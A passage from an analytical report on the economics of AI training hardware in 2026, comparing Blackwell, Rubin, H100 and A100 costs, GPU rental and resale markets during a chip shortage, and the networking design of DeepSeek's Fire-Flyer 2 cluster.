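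FP4 widens the gap on dense models because the H100 has no FP4 mode. A GB200 training Llama 3.1 405B in NVFP4 reaches 2,944 TFLOP/s, which lowers its cost to 18 cents, less than half the H100's 40. Switching from 8-bit to NVFP4 makes the GB300 35% faster on this model, although the chip's rated peak more than triples. This is consistent with Nvidia's November 2025 MLPerf result, in which the GB300 pretrained the same model more than four times as fast as the H100's generation. The format may hardly matter for mixture-of-experts models. The GB300 trains Nemotron 3 Super only 3% faster in NVFP4 than in 8-bit.

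SemiAnalysis also lists Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card for workstations and ordinary servers, at $0.68 an hour. Nvidia's tables contain no training results for it. The card would have to sustain 478 TFLOP/s to match the H100 on Llama 3.1 405B, and about 780 to match the racks. Either speed would be hard to reach on a model that size because the card has no NVLink.

### What a 72-chip NVLink group is worth

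On Llama 3.1 405B, the H100 and the GB200 both reach about 42% of their FP8 peaks, so the GB200 is faster only because its peak is higher. On DeepSeek-V3, the H100 reaches 17% of its peak and the GB200 reaches 26%.

Most of the loss comes from communication. The experts sit on different chips, so at every expert layer each chip sends its tokens to the chips that hold the experts they need and then collects the results, in both the forward and backward passes. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a technical report by Nvidia, found that without optimization this exchange can take up to 60% of DeepSeek-V3's training time. There is also little arithmetic to overlap with the exchange, because each token uses so few parameters. The experts are small too, so their matrix multiplications leave part of the chip idle. Matrix multiplication takes about 70% of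 the running time for Llama 3 405B but less than half for DeepSeek-V3.

A GB200 can send 900 GB a second to other chips in its NVLink group, while the networks between servers in 2024 carried about 50 GB a second. An H100's NVLink group has only eight chips. Nvidia's H100 benchmark spreads the model's experts over 64 chips, so most of the traffic between those chips has to use the slower network. In a 72-chip GB200 rack, all of that traffic can stay on NVLink.

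Comparing the B300 and GB300 comes close to isolating this effect, because they are versions of the same chip in groups of different sizes. The GB300 is 11% faster on Qwen3 30B, a model small enough to train on eight chips, and 79% faster on DeepSeek-V3. Nvidia spreads DeepSeek-V3's experts over 32 chips and divides the model into two stages when it uses racks, but with B300 servers it keeps the experts within eight chips and has to use eight stages. The rack adds only 2% to the hourly cost but cuts the cost of an effective FLOP on DeepSeek-V3 from 68 to 39 cents.

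Any substitute with weaker links would have the same problem. A buyer could avoid some of the loss by training a dense model, but according to Nvidia's technical report, recent mixture-of-experts models have cost about a tenth as much to train as dense models of the same quality. Costs are therefore comparable only for the same model. Dense training on an H100 at 40 cents is not a better deal than DeepSeek-V3 at 96 cents, because the operations used to train DeepSeek-V3 achieve more.

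### From benchmarks to real runs

All these speeds come from short tests by Nvidia, which sells the chips. Its mixture-of-experts benchmarks force the router to give every expert an equal share of the tokens, whereas in real training some experts get too many and others sit idle. Reflection AI's run gives some idea of how much slower real training can be. Its GB300s reached 21% of a BF16 peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s at steady speed, or about 470 TFLOP/s, which is less than a third of Nvidia's DeepSeek-V3 result. Slow restarts and downtime reduced the average over the whole run to about 310 TFLOP/s. At $2.31 an hour, 10¹⁸ effective FLOP cost roughly $2.06, about five times the benchmark figure.

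Much of that gap may come from the model and the software. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reports training on up to 512 B300s, but warns that its results can't be compared directly with Nvidia's figures because the model, batch size, network and software differ. Reflection AI would presumably have fallen short of the benchmarks on H100s as well. If both chips lose the same fraction of their benchmark performance, the ratio between them stays the same, and the break-even price depends on that ratio. However, comparing a substitute's cost in a real run with 39 cents for a GB300 would be misleading.

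Reliability changes the ratio, because the older hardware still seems to fail less often. Meta counted 419 interruptions in 54 days of Llama 3 pretraining on 16,000 H100s, or one every 2,100 chip-days, according to *Mycroft* (2025). Reflection AI's 103 recoveries amount to one every 1,300 chip-days, or 1.6 times as often, though the two teams may not have counted the same events. The best published record is in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), which describes a job on about 32,000 GPUs that spent 95–97% of its time on effective training, with 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers.

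If an H100 cluster achieves 96% uptime and a GB300 cluster the 77% that Reflection AI averaged, training a dense model costs 1.3 times as much on the H100s as on the GB300s, rather than 1.6 times. With the 92% uptime that Reflection AI reached in its last stretch, the ratio is almost 1.6 again. Unreliable racks can therefore cancel about half of Blackwell's cost advantage on dense models, but the loss is mostly temporary.

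Nvidia's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* relays customer reports that suggest a similar range. Cohere trained three times as fast on GB200s. If the baseline was H100s, a unit of work would cost just over half as much on GB200s. Thinking Machines Lab trained and served models twice as fast on GB300s as on the previous generation. A GB300 costs about twice as much per hour as an H100, so at twice the speed it would save nothing.

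### The next generation

Blackwell is no longer the leading edge. Its successor, the Vera Rubin NVL72, also connects 72 chips in a rack. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that Rubin costs $3.57 per chip-hour to own and the GB300 costs $2.36. A Rubin chip therefore has to be about 1.5 times as fast as a GB300 chip to match its cost per unit of compute.

Nvidia (2026) reports that in the November 2026 MLPerf round, 1,024 Rubin chips trained DeepSeek-V3 in 4.14 minutes, while the same number of GB300s took 8.03 minutes. That makes this training run about 22% cheaper on Rubin. On the other six tests, Rubin was only 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as the GB300, so a dollar bought about as much training on either chip. Two of those tests used dense language models, but one model had only 8 billion parameters and the other, with 70 billion, was only fine-tuned, so they may not show how Rubin performs on a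 large dense model.

Rubin should have an easier first year than Blackwell did. It can run Blackwell's kernels, although engineers will have to tune them to get full speed, and Nvidia has spent two years fixing the copper backplane. Its peak FP8 and FP4 throughput is twice Blackwell's, so better software could bring the other workloads closer to a doubling. For now, Rubin raises the H100's cost disadvantage on DeepSeek-V3 from about 2.5 times to 3.2 times but barely changes it on dense models.

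## A100s and H100s still at work in the shortage of 2026

CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips, has a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after the chip came out. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reports that the company disclosed the contract in August 2026. CoreWeave has already paid for its A100s, so it only has to decide whether to keep them running. Blackwell racks beat even the H100, which is a generation newer than the A100, on cost by a wide margin, but that comparison includes the price of the chips.

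### When an old chip stops paying

The purchase price of an installed chip is a sunk cost. Switching the chip off saves only electricity, space and upkeep, so it is worth running as long as it earns more than those three cost.

An A100 has a rated power of 400 watts. If its share of the rest of the server and the network uses another 400 watts, each chip accounts for 800 watts. At the same 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour and 14% facility overhead as before, electricity costs 7.6 cents per chip-hour. Assuming round figures of $150 a month per kilowatt for space and 10 cents per chip-hour for repairs and staff, the total running cost is 34 cents per chip-hour. A site with power at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour and 40% overhead would pay 43 cents.

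A100s rent for several times their running cost. AIMultiple, a technology research firm, puts the median advertised price in November at $1.94 an hour. At that rate, an A100 rented only 18% of the time would cover its running cost. Some owners accept much less. overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices* shows the cheapest A100 on the marketplace Vast.ai at 53 cents an hour on 14 November, up from about 27 cents a week earlier. The earlier price would have covered electricity, but not space and staff as well.

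An owner can still sell the chip, so they should also compare a year's earnings with the resale value it would lose over that year. Selling it doesn't retire it, though, since the buyer will presumably run it. A chip leaves the world's stock of compute only when no one can earn enough from it to cover its running cost, or when its place is needed for something better.

Without a shortage, A100s used for training might already be worth scrapping. At 50% utilization in BF16, an A100 does 0.56 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour. A GB200 does the same amount of dense training in FP8 for about 13 cents, including its purchase price. If anyone could get GB200s at cost, nobody would pay more than 13 cents for an hour of training on an A100, and an owner who spends 34 cents an hour running one should scrap it, even if the chip was free. So most of the A100's rent in 2026 comes from the scarcity of newer chips or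 from work other than training.

Running models is a large part of that other work, and the A100 is more competitive there. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, from the compute trading platform Ornn, looks at gpt-oss-120b, an open model that uses only 5.1 billion parameters per token. At full load and the rents of 1 September 2026, a million output tokens cost 12 cents on an A100 and 27 cents on an H100. The speeds behind these figures come from different third-party setups, so the exact ratio is doubtful. Still, a developer who wants to rent A100s for training has to outbid customers who get good value from them for running models.

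### Compute per watt

Old chips also use more electricity for the same work. The table shows each chip's peak BF16 rate divided by its rated power. The last column gives the cost of electricity for the chip alone, without the rest of the server. It assumes 50% utilization, full rated power draw, and the same power price and overhead as above.

| Chip | Peak TFLOP/s | Rated watts | TFLOP/s per watt | Electricity per 10¹⁸ effective FLOP |
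|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | about 2,500 | 1,200 | 2.08 | 2.5 cents |
| H100 | 989 | 700 | 1.41 | 3.7 cents |
| A100 | 312 | 400 | 0.78 | 6.8 cents |
| RTX 4090 | 165 | 450 | 0.37 | 14.4 cents |
| RTX 5090 | 209.5 | 575 | 0.36 | 14.5 cents |

An A100 needs 2.7 times as much power as a GB200 for the same peak rate, and the gaming cards need almost six times as much. The RTX 5090 is no more efficient than the older RTX 4090.

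Where power is cheap and plentiful, extra electricity use matters little for data-center chips. The A100's extra electricity costs about 4 cents per 10¹⁸ FLOP, and doubling the power price would add another 4 cents. For gaming cards, the extra electricity costs 12 cents, half the total cost of dense training on a GB200, so it matters more even where power is cheap.

The calculation changes at a site that cannot get more power. Barkr's *GPU Resale vs Rental* (2026), a report by a firm that values collateral for lenders, cites median waits of five to seven years for a grid connection in congested markets. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) says 50 megawatts can run about 24,000 GB300s, or 2.1 kilowatts per chip with everything included. The same power could run about 55,000 A100s at 0.91 kilowatts each, but the GB300s would have about three times the total peak BF16 throughput, and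 FP8 would widen the gap.

At such a site, each A100 uses as much power as 0.44 of a GB300, and the owner should count the income lost by not running the GB300 as a cost. In late November, a B300, which is the same chip outside a rack, rented for $10.85 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). A GB300 costs $2.31 an hour to own. If it rented for the same price as a B300, 0.44 of one would earn $3.74 an hour after costs, compared with $1.60 for the A100. The owner should replace the A100 if new chips are available at normal prices. The two options would earn the same if a GB300 rented for about $6 an hour.

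GPU clusters need 50 to 120 kilowatts per rack, by Barkr's figures, which is more than conventional data centers can handle. The owner of an older building may have enough total power for a new rack but be unable to install it without rebuilding the cooling and wiring. In that case, keeping the A100s running does not displace newer chips.

Analysts disagree about whether power was the main limit in 2026. Barkr argued in April that the bottleneck had moved from chips to the electrical substation, and that grid and other non-GPU constraints had delayed about half of the data centers planned for the year. A month later, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reported in *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) that power had been the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025, but that chip production had since become the tighter one. The report also notes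 that Meta was extending the lives of some older data centers because it couldn't buy new servers fast enough.

A production cap would bring about something closer to the situation CNAS describes. With fewer new chips to install, there would be less competition for powered space, and inefficient chips could stay installed. The A100's poor efficiency would then matter mainly through its electricity bill, which is small.

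### Rents during the shortage

The 2026 shortage is the closest thing to an experiment on how scarcity affects old chips. The H100 had already been through one boom and bust, with its rent falling from over $8 an hour to about $2, as Latent Space's *$2 H100s* described. In October 2025 a one-year contract cost $1.70 an hour, and most observers expected a further fall as Blackwell chips spread.

Instead, the price rose to $2.35 by March. SemiAnalysis found on-demand capacity sold out for every type of chip. When it looked for 64 H100s or H200s, half of the providers it asked had none left. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed to two or three years earlier. Demand for AI agents and for image and video generation had surged. Memory prices had also jumped, and server makers raised their own prices by even more, so some operators delayed or abandoned new clusters.

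The table compares SemiAnalysis' one-year contract prices, using the midpoint of each range, with short-term prices. The short-term prices up to September come from Ornn's index, as reported by Tunguz for March and April, LeoDex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows* (2026) for May, FutureSearch's *January 2027* (2026) for June, and 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, for August and September. The H200's price was calculated from Tunguz's figures for the B200's price and how much more it cost than the H200. The November prices come from EconoTimes and may be from a different index.

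| Month | H100, one-year contract | H100, short-term | H200, short-term | B200, short-term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $1.70 | – | – | – |
| January 2026 | $1.78 | – | – | – |
| March | $2.35 | – | $2.03 | $2.31 |
| April | $2.40 | – | $3.15 | $4.95 |
| May (high) | – | $2.94 | – | – |
| June | – | – | $3.47–3.78 | – |
| August | – | $2.69 | – | – |
| September | – | $3.28 | $4.56 | $6.75 |
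| November | – | $2.95 | $6.88 | $9.52 |

Ornn's short-term A100 price rose too, by 20% between March and September. Over the same months, the share of listed A100s that were rented rose from 74% to 90%, even though providers listed 13% more of them. With both price and occupancy higher, the average listed A100 earned about 46% more.

The scarcity of new chips raised the price of old ones, but the newest chips rose most. The B200's rent roughly quadrupled between March and November, while the H100's rose far less. By November, the H100 was the better buy for renters doing training like that in Nvidia's DeepSeek-V3 benchmark, even with no cap in force. On that benchmark, 10¹⁸ effective FLOP cost an owner 96 cents on an H100 and 66 cents on a B200, but at November rents the same work cost $2.42 on an H100 and $3.61 on a B200.

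정 attributes September's jump in H100 rents to companies that couldn't get enough Blackwell and Rubin chips. Yet JPMorgan estimated in June that shipments of new chips would rise from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026, as Parekh (2026) reported in *AI*. Rents rose because demand grew faster than supply. A cap would limit supply directly, and perhaps for years, so 2026 is better evidence for the direction of a cap's effect on rents than for its size.

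### Why the indices disagree

In mid-October, one index put H100 rental at $2.74 an hour and another at $3.53. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), the lower figure covers completed rentals from neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, and gives more weight to larger deals. The higher figure is the median of 36 advertised rates from 34 providers. The transaction price is the better starting point for a cost calculation because an advertised rate may not be one that anyone has paid.

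Other indices measure different parts of the market:

- Ornn counts only completed transactions at short-term prices. Chowdhry (2026), in *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts*, reports that the exchange plans to settle futures against it.
- SemiAnalysis' one-year contract price comes from a monthly survey of more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers. Contracts of six months or longer make up most of the market, and their prices are seldom public.
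- The composite in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* is an hourly average of prices from clouds and marketplaces, with the largest clouds weighted most heavily. For the H100, it also includes the survey.
- Silicon Data (2025) collects prices from many rental platforms and adjusts them for differences in how providers configure their H100s.

The choice of price measure can hide a shortage completely. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the composite stayed between $2.80 and $2.84, while the one-year contract price rose 38%. Cloud companies rarely change their posted on-demand prices and let the chips sell out instead. By February, on-demand H100s were unavailable, though they still had a posted price.

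By late November, reports conflicted on whether rents were rising or falling. SpaceX, which rents Blackwell chips to Anthropic, Google and others, cut its price for small clusters from $15 or more an hour to between $10 and $12. Parekh reports that Anthropic decided not to renew a lease on about 50,000 H200s, which SpaceX then offered for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, against a market rate of $6.53. 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026) relays a report by The Information, a technology news site, that rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen 30–40% within weeks. Elon Musk confirmed SpaceX's cut but said prices for large training clusters were still rising. EconoTimes reported that rents for the H100, H200 and B200 rose in the week to 28 November, while only the B300's fell.

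Much of the conflict comes from comparing different periods and products. Ornn's B200 price fell 8.8% between 8 and 24 November, so a 4.7% gain in the week to the 28th could be a partial recovery. The price of a three-year lease depends on what customers expect chips to be worth in 2029, while the price of a short-term rental depends on current demand. A large cluster with fast networking is also a different product from a few spare servers. Both sets of figures show the B300's price falling, and The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports that brokers see startups quietly trying to re-let capacity. The market for the newest chips probably loosened, but it is less clear whether rents for older ones had begun to fall.

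One reason was that new US export rules stopped Chinese companies from using advanced chips in Southeast Asian data centers, and some of those chips became available to American customers. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply. If that is correct, rents were falling because the shortage that had raised them in the spring had become a surplus.

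### What used chips sell for

Estimates of the second-hand price of an A100 differ by a factor of three. *The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (2026), by the reseller Standard Mobile Company, puts used A100s at $2,800–4,500 in April 2026. Barkr puts them at $10,000–15,000 in the same month.

Both price ranges are hard to believe. Barkr's matches the A100's price when new, yet Barkr also finds that GPUs lose 30–40% of their list price in the first year. The reseller's range looks too low for what an A100 can earn. Suppose A100s rent for 78% of the advertised price, as H100s did in October, or about $1.50 an hour. At 90% occupancy and a running cost of 34 cents an hour, each would earn about $8,800 a year after running costs. A buyer would recover the purchase price in four to six months at the reseller's price and in 14 to 20 months at Barkr's.

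Some of the gap may arise because the buyer of a loose chip still needs a compatible server and a powered place to put it. Barkr reports that complete eight-chip servers sell about four times as fast as single cards, and that a server already running in a data center with secure power is worth more than one in a warehouse.

Prices in China suggest that scarcity alone could move an A100 from the lower estimate to the upper one. In June, James (2026) reported in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* that used A100 servers there had tripled in price to as much as $82,000 after a crackdown on smuggling and a customs freeze. For a server with eight chips, that is a rise from about $3,400 to $10,250 per chip. Buyers also began repurposing gaming cards. This market is small and partly illegal, but like the H20 sales, it gives an idea of what buyers will pay when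 they can't get better chips.

The H100's resale price is less disputed. Barkr puts it at $25,000–30,000, down from a peak of over $40,000 in late 2023. That is still at least as much as large buyers paid for a new H100 in 2025. New H100 servers have apparently become more expensive. Hashrate Index's *Announcement* gives a median asking price of $40,555 per chip, up from about $23,750 in August 2025, though sellers may accept less.

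Barkr argues that resale prices move independently of rents, since its resale index reached a record in March 2026 while H100 rents were 60–70% below their 2024 peak. The timing weakens this argument, because the index made its largest monthly gain, 7.65%, in the same month that SemiAnalysis found rental capacity almost impossible to get.

### How fast chips lose value

In November 2025, the investor Michael Burry accused the large cloud companies of understating depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. He argued that they spread the cost of their chips over five or six years even though Nvidia now releases a new architecture roughly every year. Amazon had already shortened the assumed life of some servers to five years, which reduced its net income by $677 million over nine months. Barkr quotes a bank's chief executive as saying that nobody "really knows the economic shelf life"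 of a GPU.

Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said A100s sold six years earlier were still fully utilized. CoreWeave's chief executive, Mike Intrator, said the company rented out a batch of H100s again at 95% of the original price as soon as their contract ended. Microsoft kept its V100s, the generation before the A100, in service for about seven and a half years. Ornn's analysts estimate that an A100 on a five-year lease rents for 80% of the one-month price, compared with 44–60% for newer chips. These figures are not offers that a customer could accept.

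Almost everyone quoted has a financial interest in the answer. Burry bets against companies' shares, Nvidia and CoreWeave sell or rent the chips, and Ornn sells the price data. They are also partly arguing about different things, because a chip can stay in use for nine years and still lose most of its value in the first three. CoreWeave's A100 contract is good evidence of a long working life, but if the rent is low enough, it is also consistent with everything Burry says about value.

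H100 contract prices partly support both sides. In SemiAnalysis' figures, the middle of the range fell 43%, from about $2.98 in late 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025, which is the kind of decline Burry had in mind. By April 2026 the price had recovered more than half of that loss and was back to its mid-2024 level. Intrator's claim that older chips now rent "at or above where it was years ago" therefore holds for the H100 compared with 2024, but not with 2023.

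Burry's argument depends on a steady supply of better chips, since an old chip loses value mainly when customers can get something better for the same money. A cap would restrict that supply, so old chips would hold their value better. Their current owners would gain, but a developer who planned to buy A100s as a cheap substitute would save less.

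## DeepSeek's cluster of 10,000 A100s with cheap networking

Training a large model on A100s also requires servers and a network to connect them. In 2021 the Chinese investment firm High-Flyer, from which the AI company DeepSeek later grew, designed a cluster of 10,000 A100s with far less networking than Nvidia's own systems have. DeepSeek later trained language models on this cluster, called Fire-Flyer 2. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) puts its price at about half that of a cluster of Nvidia's A100 servers.

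### What the design leaves out

Nvidia's eight-chip server, the DGX-A100, connects all its chips over NVLink and has nine InfiniBand network cards, each carrying 200 gigabits (25 GB) a second. Fire-Flyer 2 uses the version of the A100 that plugs into a PCIe slot. Its servers originally had no NVLink, and the eight chips in each server share one network card. Each server also has half the CPU cores and a quarter of the main memory of a DGX-A100.

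A cluster with fewer network cards needs fewer switches. Training clusters usually arrange their switches in a fat-tree, in which each bottom-layer switch uses half its ports for servers and half to reach the layer above. If each switch has k ports, two layers can connect k²/2 network cards and three layers can connect k³/4. High-Flyer's switches had 40 ports, so two layers could connect 800 cards and three could connect 16,000. A DGX cluster with 10,000 chips has about 10,000 connections, so it needs three layers and 1,320 switches. Fire-Flyer 2 has about 1,250 servers with one connection each. Two 800-port networks joined by a few links are enough for these and the storage servers, and they use only 122 switches.

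| | Fire-Flyer 2 | DGX-A100 cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit matrix multiplication, per chip | 220 TFLOP/s | 263 TFLOP/s |
| Power per server | 2,500 W | 4,200 W |
| Price of servers (relative units) | 11,250 | 19,000 |
| Price of network | 350 | 4,000 |
| Total price | 11,600 | 23,000 |

Fire-Flyer 2 has about 83% of the DGX cluster's speed at 50% of its price, so a unit of speed costs about 60% as much. It also uses about 28% less electricity for the same amount of matrix multiplication. Both versions of the A100 have the same rated peak, but the PCIe card has a lower power limit (250 watts instead of 400), which probably explains the lower speed. The network does not contribute to the difference.

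Switches and cabling account for about a third of the saving, and cheaper servers for the rest. Part of the server saving is also an interconnect saving, since a DGX-A100 contains the NVLink switches and, presumably, the extra network cards. Most of the network saving came from having eight chips share a card. Splitting the network in two saved much less. An and colleagues calculate that the same servers on a conventional three-layer network would have cost 11,850 units, only 2% more.

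These figures cover hardware prices and matrix multiplication. A full training run also has to move data between chips, and how much it moves depends on how the developer divides the work.

### Three ways to divide a model, and the traffic each creates

In data parallelism, each chip holds a complete copy of the model and processes different text. At the end of each step, the chips add up their gradients, the numbers that determine how much to adjust each parameter. At 2 bytes per gradient, a model with a billion parameters produces 2 GB of gradients per chip in each step. That amount does not grow with the amount of text, so a developer can reduce communication time relative to computation by processing more text per step.

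In pipeline parallelism, each chip holds a few consecutive layers and passes its output to the chip with the next layers. According to *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library* (2025), the size of each transfer is the number of texts × their length in tokens × the width of the model × the bytes per number. With four texts of 2,048 tokens, a width of 8,192 and 2 bytes per number, each transfer is 134 MB, which a 200-gigabit network card can send in about 5 milliseconds.

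Tensor parallelism splits every layer across chips, so each chip does part of each large multiplication. The chips then have to combine their partial results several times per layer. *TACO* (2026), which proposes a way to compress this traffic, notes that the exchange is sensitive to bandwidth and delay because it happens synchronously at every layer.

Tensor parallelism moves much more data than pipeline parallelism. From the formulas in *On Harnessing Idle Compute at the Edge for Foundation Model Training* (2025), the ratio of tensor to pipeline traffic is 2tL ÷ (p − 1), where t is the number of chips that share a layer, L the number of layers and p the number of pipeline stages. With 80 layers, eight chips sharing each layer and eight pipeline stages, the ratio is about 180. *UB-Mesh* (2025), a proposal for a data-center network, attributes about 97% of training traffic to tensor parallelism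 and the related practice of splitting long texts across chips.

Most large runs combine several of these methods. On a cluster with slow links, the developer should use tensor parallelism only between chips that have a fast connection, or not at all, and use the slow network for data and pipeline parallelism. Mixture-of-experts models also exchange tokens between experts, which can add heavy network traffic.

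### How software hid the slow links

When Fire-Flyer 2 was designed, most of the models its owners had in mind were under a billion parameters and fitted on one chip. Data parallelism was enough, so the main job was to add up gradients quickly.

Nvidia's standard communication library, NCCL, combined gradients slowly on these servers because it sends each piece of data over PCIe almost twice as often as necessary. High-Flyer's engineers wrote a replacement called HFReduce. Each chip copies its gradients into the server's main memory, where the CPUs add up the sets from all eight chips. The servers then exchange these sums over the network and return the total to the chips. In tests on 16 to 1,440 chips, HFReduce handled 6.3–8.1 GB a second, compared with 1.6–4.8 GB for NCCL. At those speeds, combining the gradients of a billion-parameter model takes about 0.3 seconds per step with HFReduce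 and between 0.4 and 1.3 seconds with NCCL.

Most of that time need not delay training. The backward pass works from the last layer to the first, so HFReduce can start adding up the last layer's gradients while the chips are still computing those of earlier layers. NCCL can also overlap the two, but it uses some of the arithmetic cores that training needs, while HFReduce uses a separate copying unit. Training VGG16, an image-recognition model, took half as long with HFReduce as with NCCL.

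With pipeline parallelism, the eight chips in a server might all use its one network card at once. The engineers assigned each of the eight chips to a different copy of the model and staggered the copies so that their transfers happened at different times.

This work took several dozen in-house developers. An and colleagues say the development cost a fraction of what thousands of servers cost, which is plausible for a cluster of 10,000 chips. A buyer with 500 old A100s would have to spread the cost of similar work over one-twentieth as many chips, although some of DeepSeek's software is now open source.

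### What the cluster sustained in training

An and colleagues report step times for two language models. The table converts these into speeds at six FLOP per active parameter per token. DeepSeekMoE-16B, a mixture-of-experts model, uses about 2.8 billion parameters per token.

| Model | Chips | Time per step | Speed per chip | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 64 | 64.1 s | 159 TFLOP/s | 51% |
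| LLaMA-13B | 512 | 9.7 s | 131 TFLOP/s | 42% |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 40 | 79.6 s | 100 TFLOP/s | 32% |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 320 | 10.7 s | 93 TFLOP/s | 30% |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 640 | 6.5 s | 76 TFLOP/s | 24% |

When LLaMA-13B was trained on eight times as many chips, each chip kept 82% of its speed. The paper gives 91%, but its step times don't support that. For DeepSeekMoE-16B, each chip kept 93% of its speed on 320 chips and 76% on 640.

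Some of this loss would occur on any network. The tests divide a fixed amount of text among more copies of the model as the cluster grows, so each copy has less text to keep its pipeline full. DeepSeekMoE-16B ran in a ten-stage pipeline. If each copy takes one text at a time, chips in a 40-chip cluster spend about 1% of their time waiting, compared with 11% in a 640-chip cluster. That would explain almost half of the slowdown at 640 chips and most of it at 320.

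The paper doesn't train the same models on a DGX cluster, but its prices can be used to calculate how fast one would have to be. A DGX cluster costs almost twice as much per chip, so it would have to sustain about 261 TFLOP/s per chip to match Fire-Flyer 2's cost of training LLaMA-13B on 512 chips. No real training run could do that, because a DGX-A100 reaches only 263 TFLOP/s per chip on matrix multiplication alone. For DeepSeekMoE-16B on 640 chips, the DGX cluster would need 150 TFLOP/s per chip, or 48% utilization, which would be very high for a mixture-of-experts model. For models of this size, the money saved on the network clearly outweighed the loss in training speed.

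This is much less certain to hold for larger models. With ten stages, each chip holds only about 1.6 billion of DeepSeekMoE-16B's parameters, so the experts in a layer could all sit on one chip and exchange tokens without using the network. That would not be possible with a model that has hundreds of billions of parameters.

### NVLink bridges, and what DeepSeek has used since

Once language models outgrew the memory of a single chip, DeepSeek added NVLink bridges, connectors that join two neighboring cards. A bridge carries 600 GB a second in both directions combined, while a PCIe slot carries about 27 GB a second each way. The bridges made tensor parallelism practical between two chips and raised the speed of HFReduce to over 10 GB a second. However, NVLink faults made up 43% of the 12,970 GPU errors that the cluster logged in a year.

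Bridges between pairs of GPUs do little for a large mixture-of-experts model, whose experts sit on many servers. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report on a later model, states that for the larger version, each 1 GB a second of interconnect bandwidth is enough to hide the expert traffic behind 6.1 TFLOP/s of computation. At that ratio, an A100 running at 220 TFLOP/s needs about 36 GB a second, but its share of Fire-Flyer 2's network card is 3 GB a second.

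DeepSeek's next cluster, described in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), had 2,048 H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 whose NVLink bandwidth Nvidia cut from 900 to 400 GB a second to comply with US export rules. To make up for this, each server had eight 400-gigabit network cards, one for each chip. DeepSeek also avoided tensor parallelism in training and changed the model to suit the hardware. The model limits each token to experts on at most four servers, and the token is sent only once to each server, where NVLink passes it on. Even so, communication occupied up to 20 of each chip's 132 cores.

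The result was 385 TFLOP/s per chip on DeepSeek-V3, counting only the attention arithmetic that the model needs. Nvidia's benchmark of the same model reached 338 TFLOP/s on H100s, which have faster NVLink. The two companies may count operations differently, but good software seems to have made up for the slower links again.

DeepSeek still saved on switches by connecting each of a server's eight cards to a separate two-layer network. Zhao and colleagues estimate that this costs $4,390 per connection, compared with $7,500 for a three-layer network. Training ran at about 273 billion tokens a day, the same speed as on a more conventional layout.

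Since then, DeepSeek appears to have moved to Nvidia's newest chips. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* finds that the published weights of both DeepSeek-V4 models contain numerical patterns matching Blackwell hardware. These patterns show which chips created the models' initial values, which is evidence, but not proof, that the same chips trained the models.

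DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that training on more domestic chips was a major priority, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. Li (2026) reports in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* that DeepSeek plans to use Huawei's Ascend 950 as the main training chip for its V5 model.

### How much network is worth buying

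A network's relative cost depends on whether it is compared with whole servers or with the GPUs alone. In the DGX cluster above, the network costs 21% as much as the servers. *OrchestrRL* (2026) compares the network with the GPUs alone, and finds that a full fat-tree with 200-gigabit links costs about 37% as much as the GPUs, rising to 59% with 400-gigabit links.

Extra bandwidth speeds up training a lot at first, then very little. *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (2026) looks at a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 128 GPUs. Raising bandwidth from 100 to 200 gigabits per second per link roughly halves the time per step. Raising it from 800 to 1,600 nearly doubles the cost of the network but saves only a small fraction of the time. The point at which more bandwidth stops helping much depends on the model and on the speed of the chip, since a slower chip produces less data to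 send each second.

The cost of networking can determine whether a cluster of old chips is cheap. A $4,390 connection costs about as much as a used A100 at the low end of reported resale prices, while sharing it among eight chips reduces the cost to about $550 per chip. This shared connection would suit a dense model that fits within a few servers, but a large mixture-of-experts model would leave the chips idle much of the time. The same tradeoff applies to clusters of gaming cards, which have even weaker links inside each server.

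### Why two half-size chips cost more than one

Networking also affects the cost of using many small chips instead of a few large ones. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), a report by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates this cost for the B30A, a chip Nvidia was then reportedly planning for China. The B30A would have half the peak rate and memory bandwidth of a B300, at a reported $22,500 instead of $53,000. The chip itself is slightly better value, but the report finds that a B30A cluster would cost about 20% more than a B300 cluster with the same total peak rate and memory bandwidth.

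The calculation weights three kinds of cost by their share of a typical frontier cluster, using Epoch AI's data:

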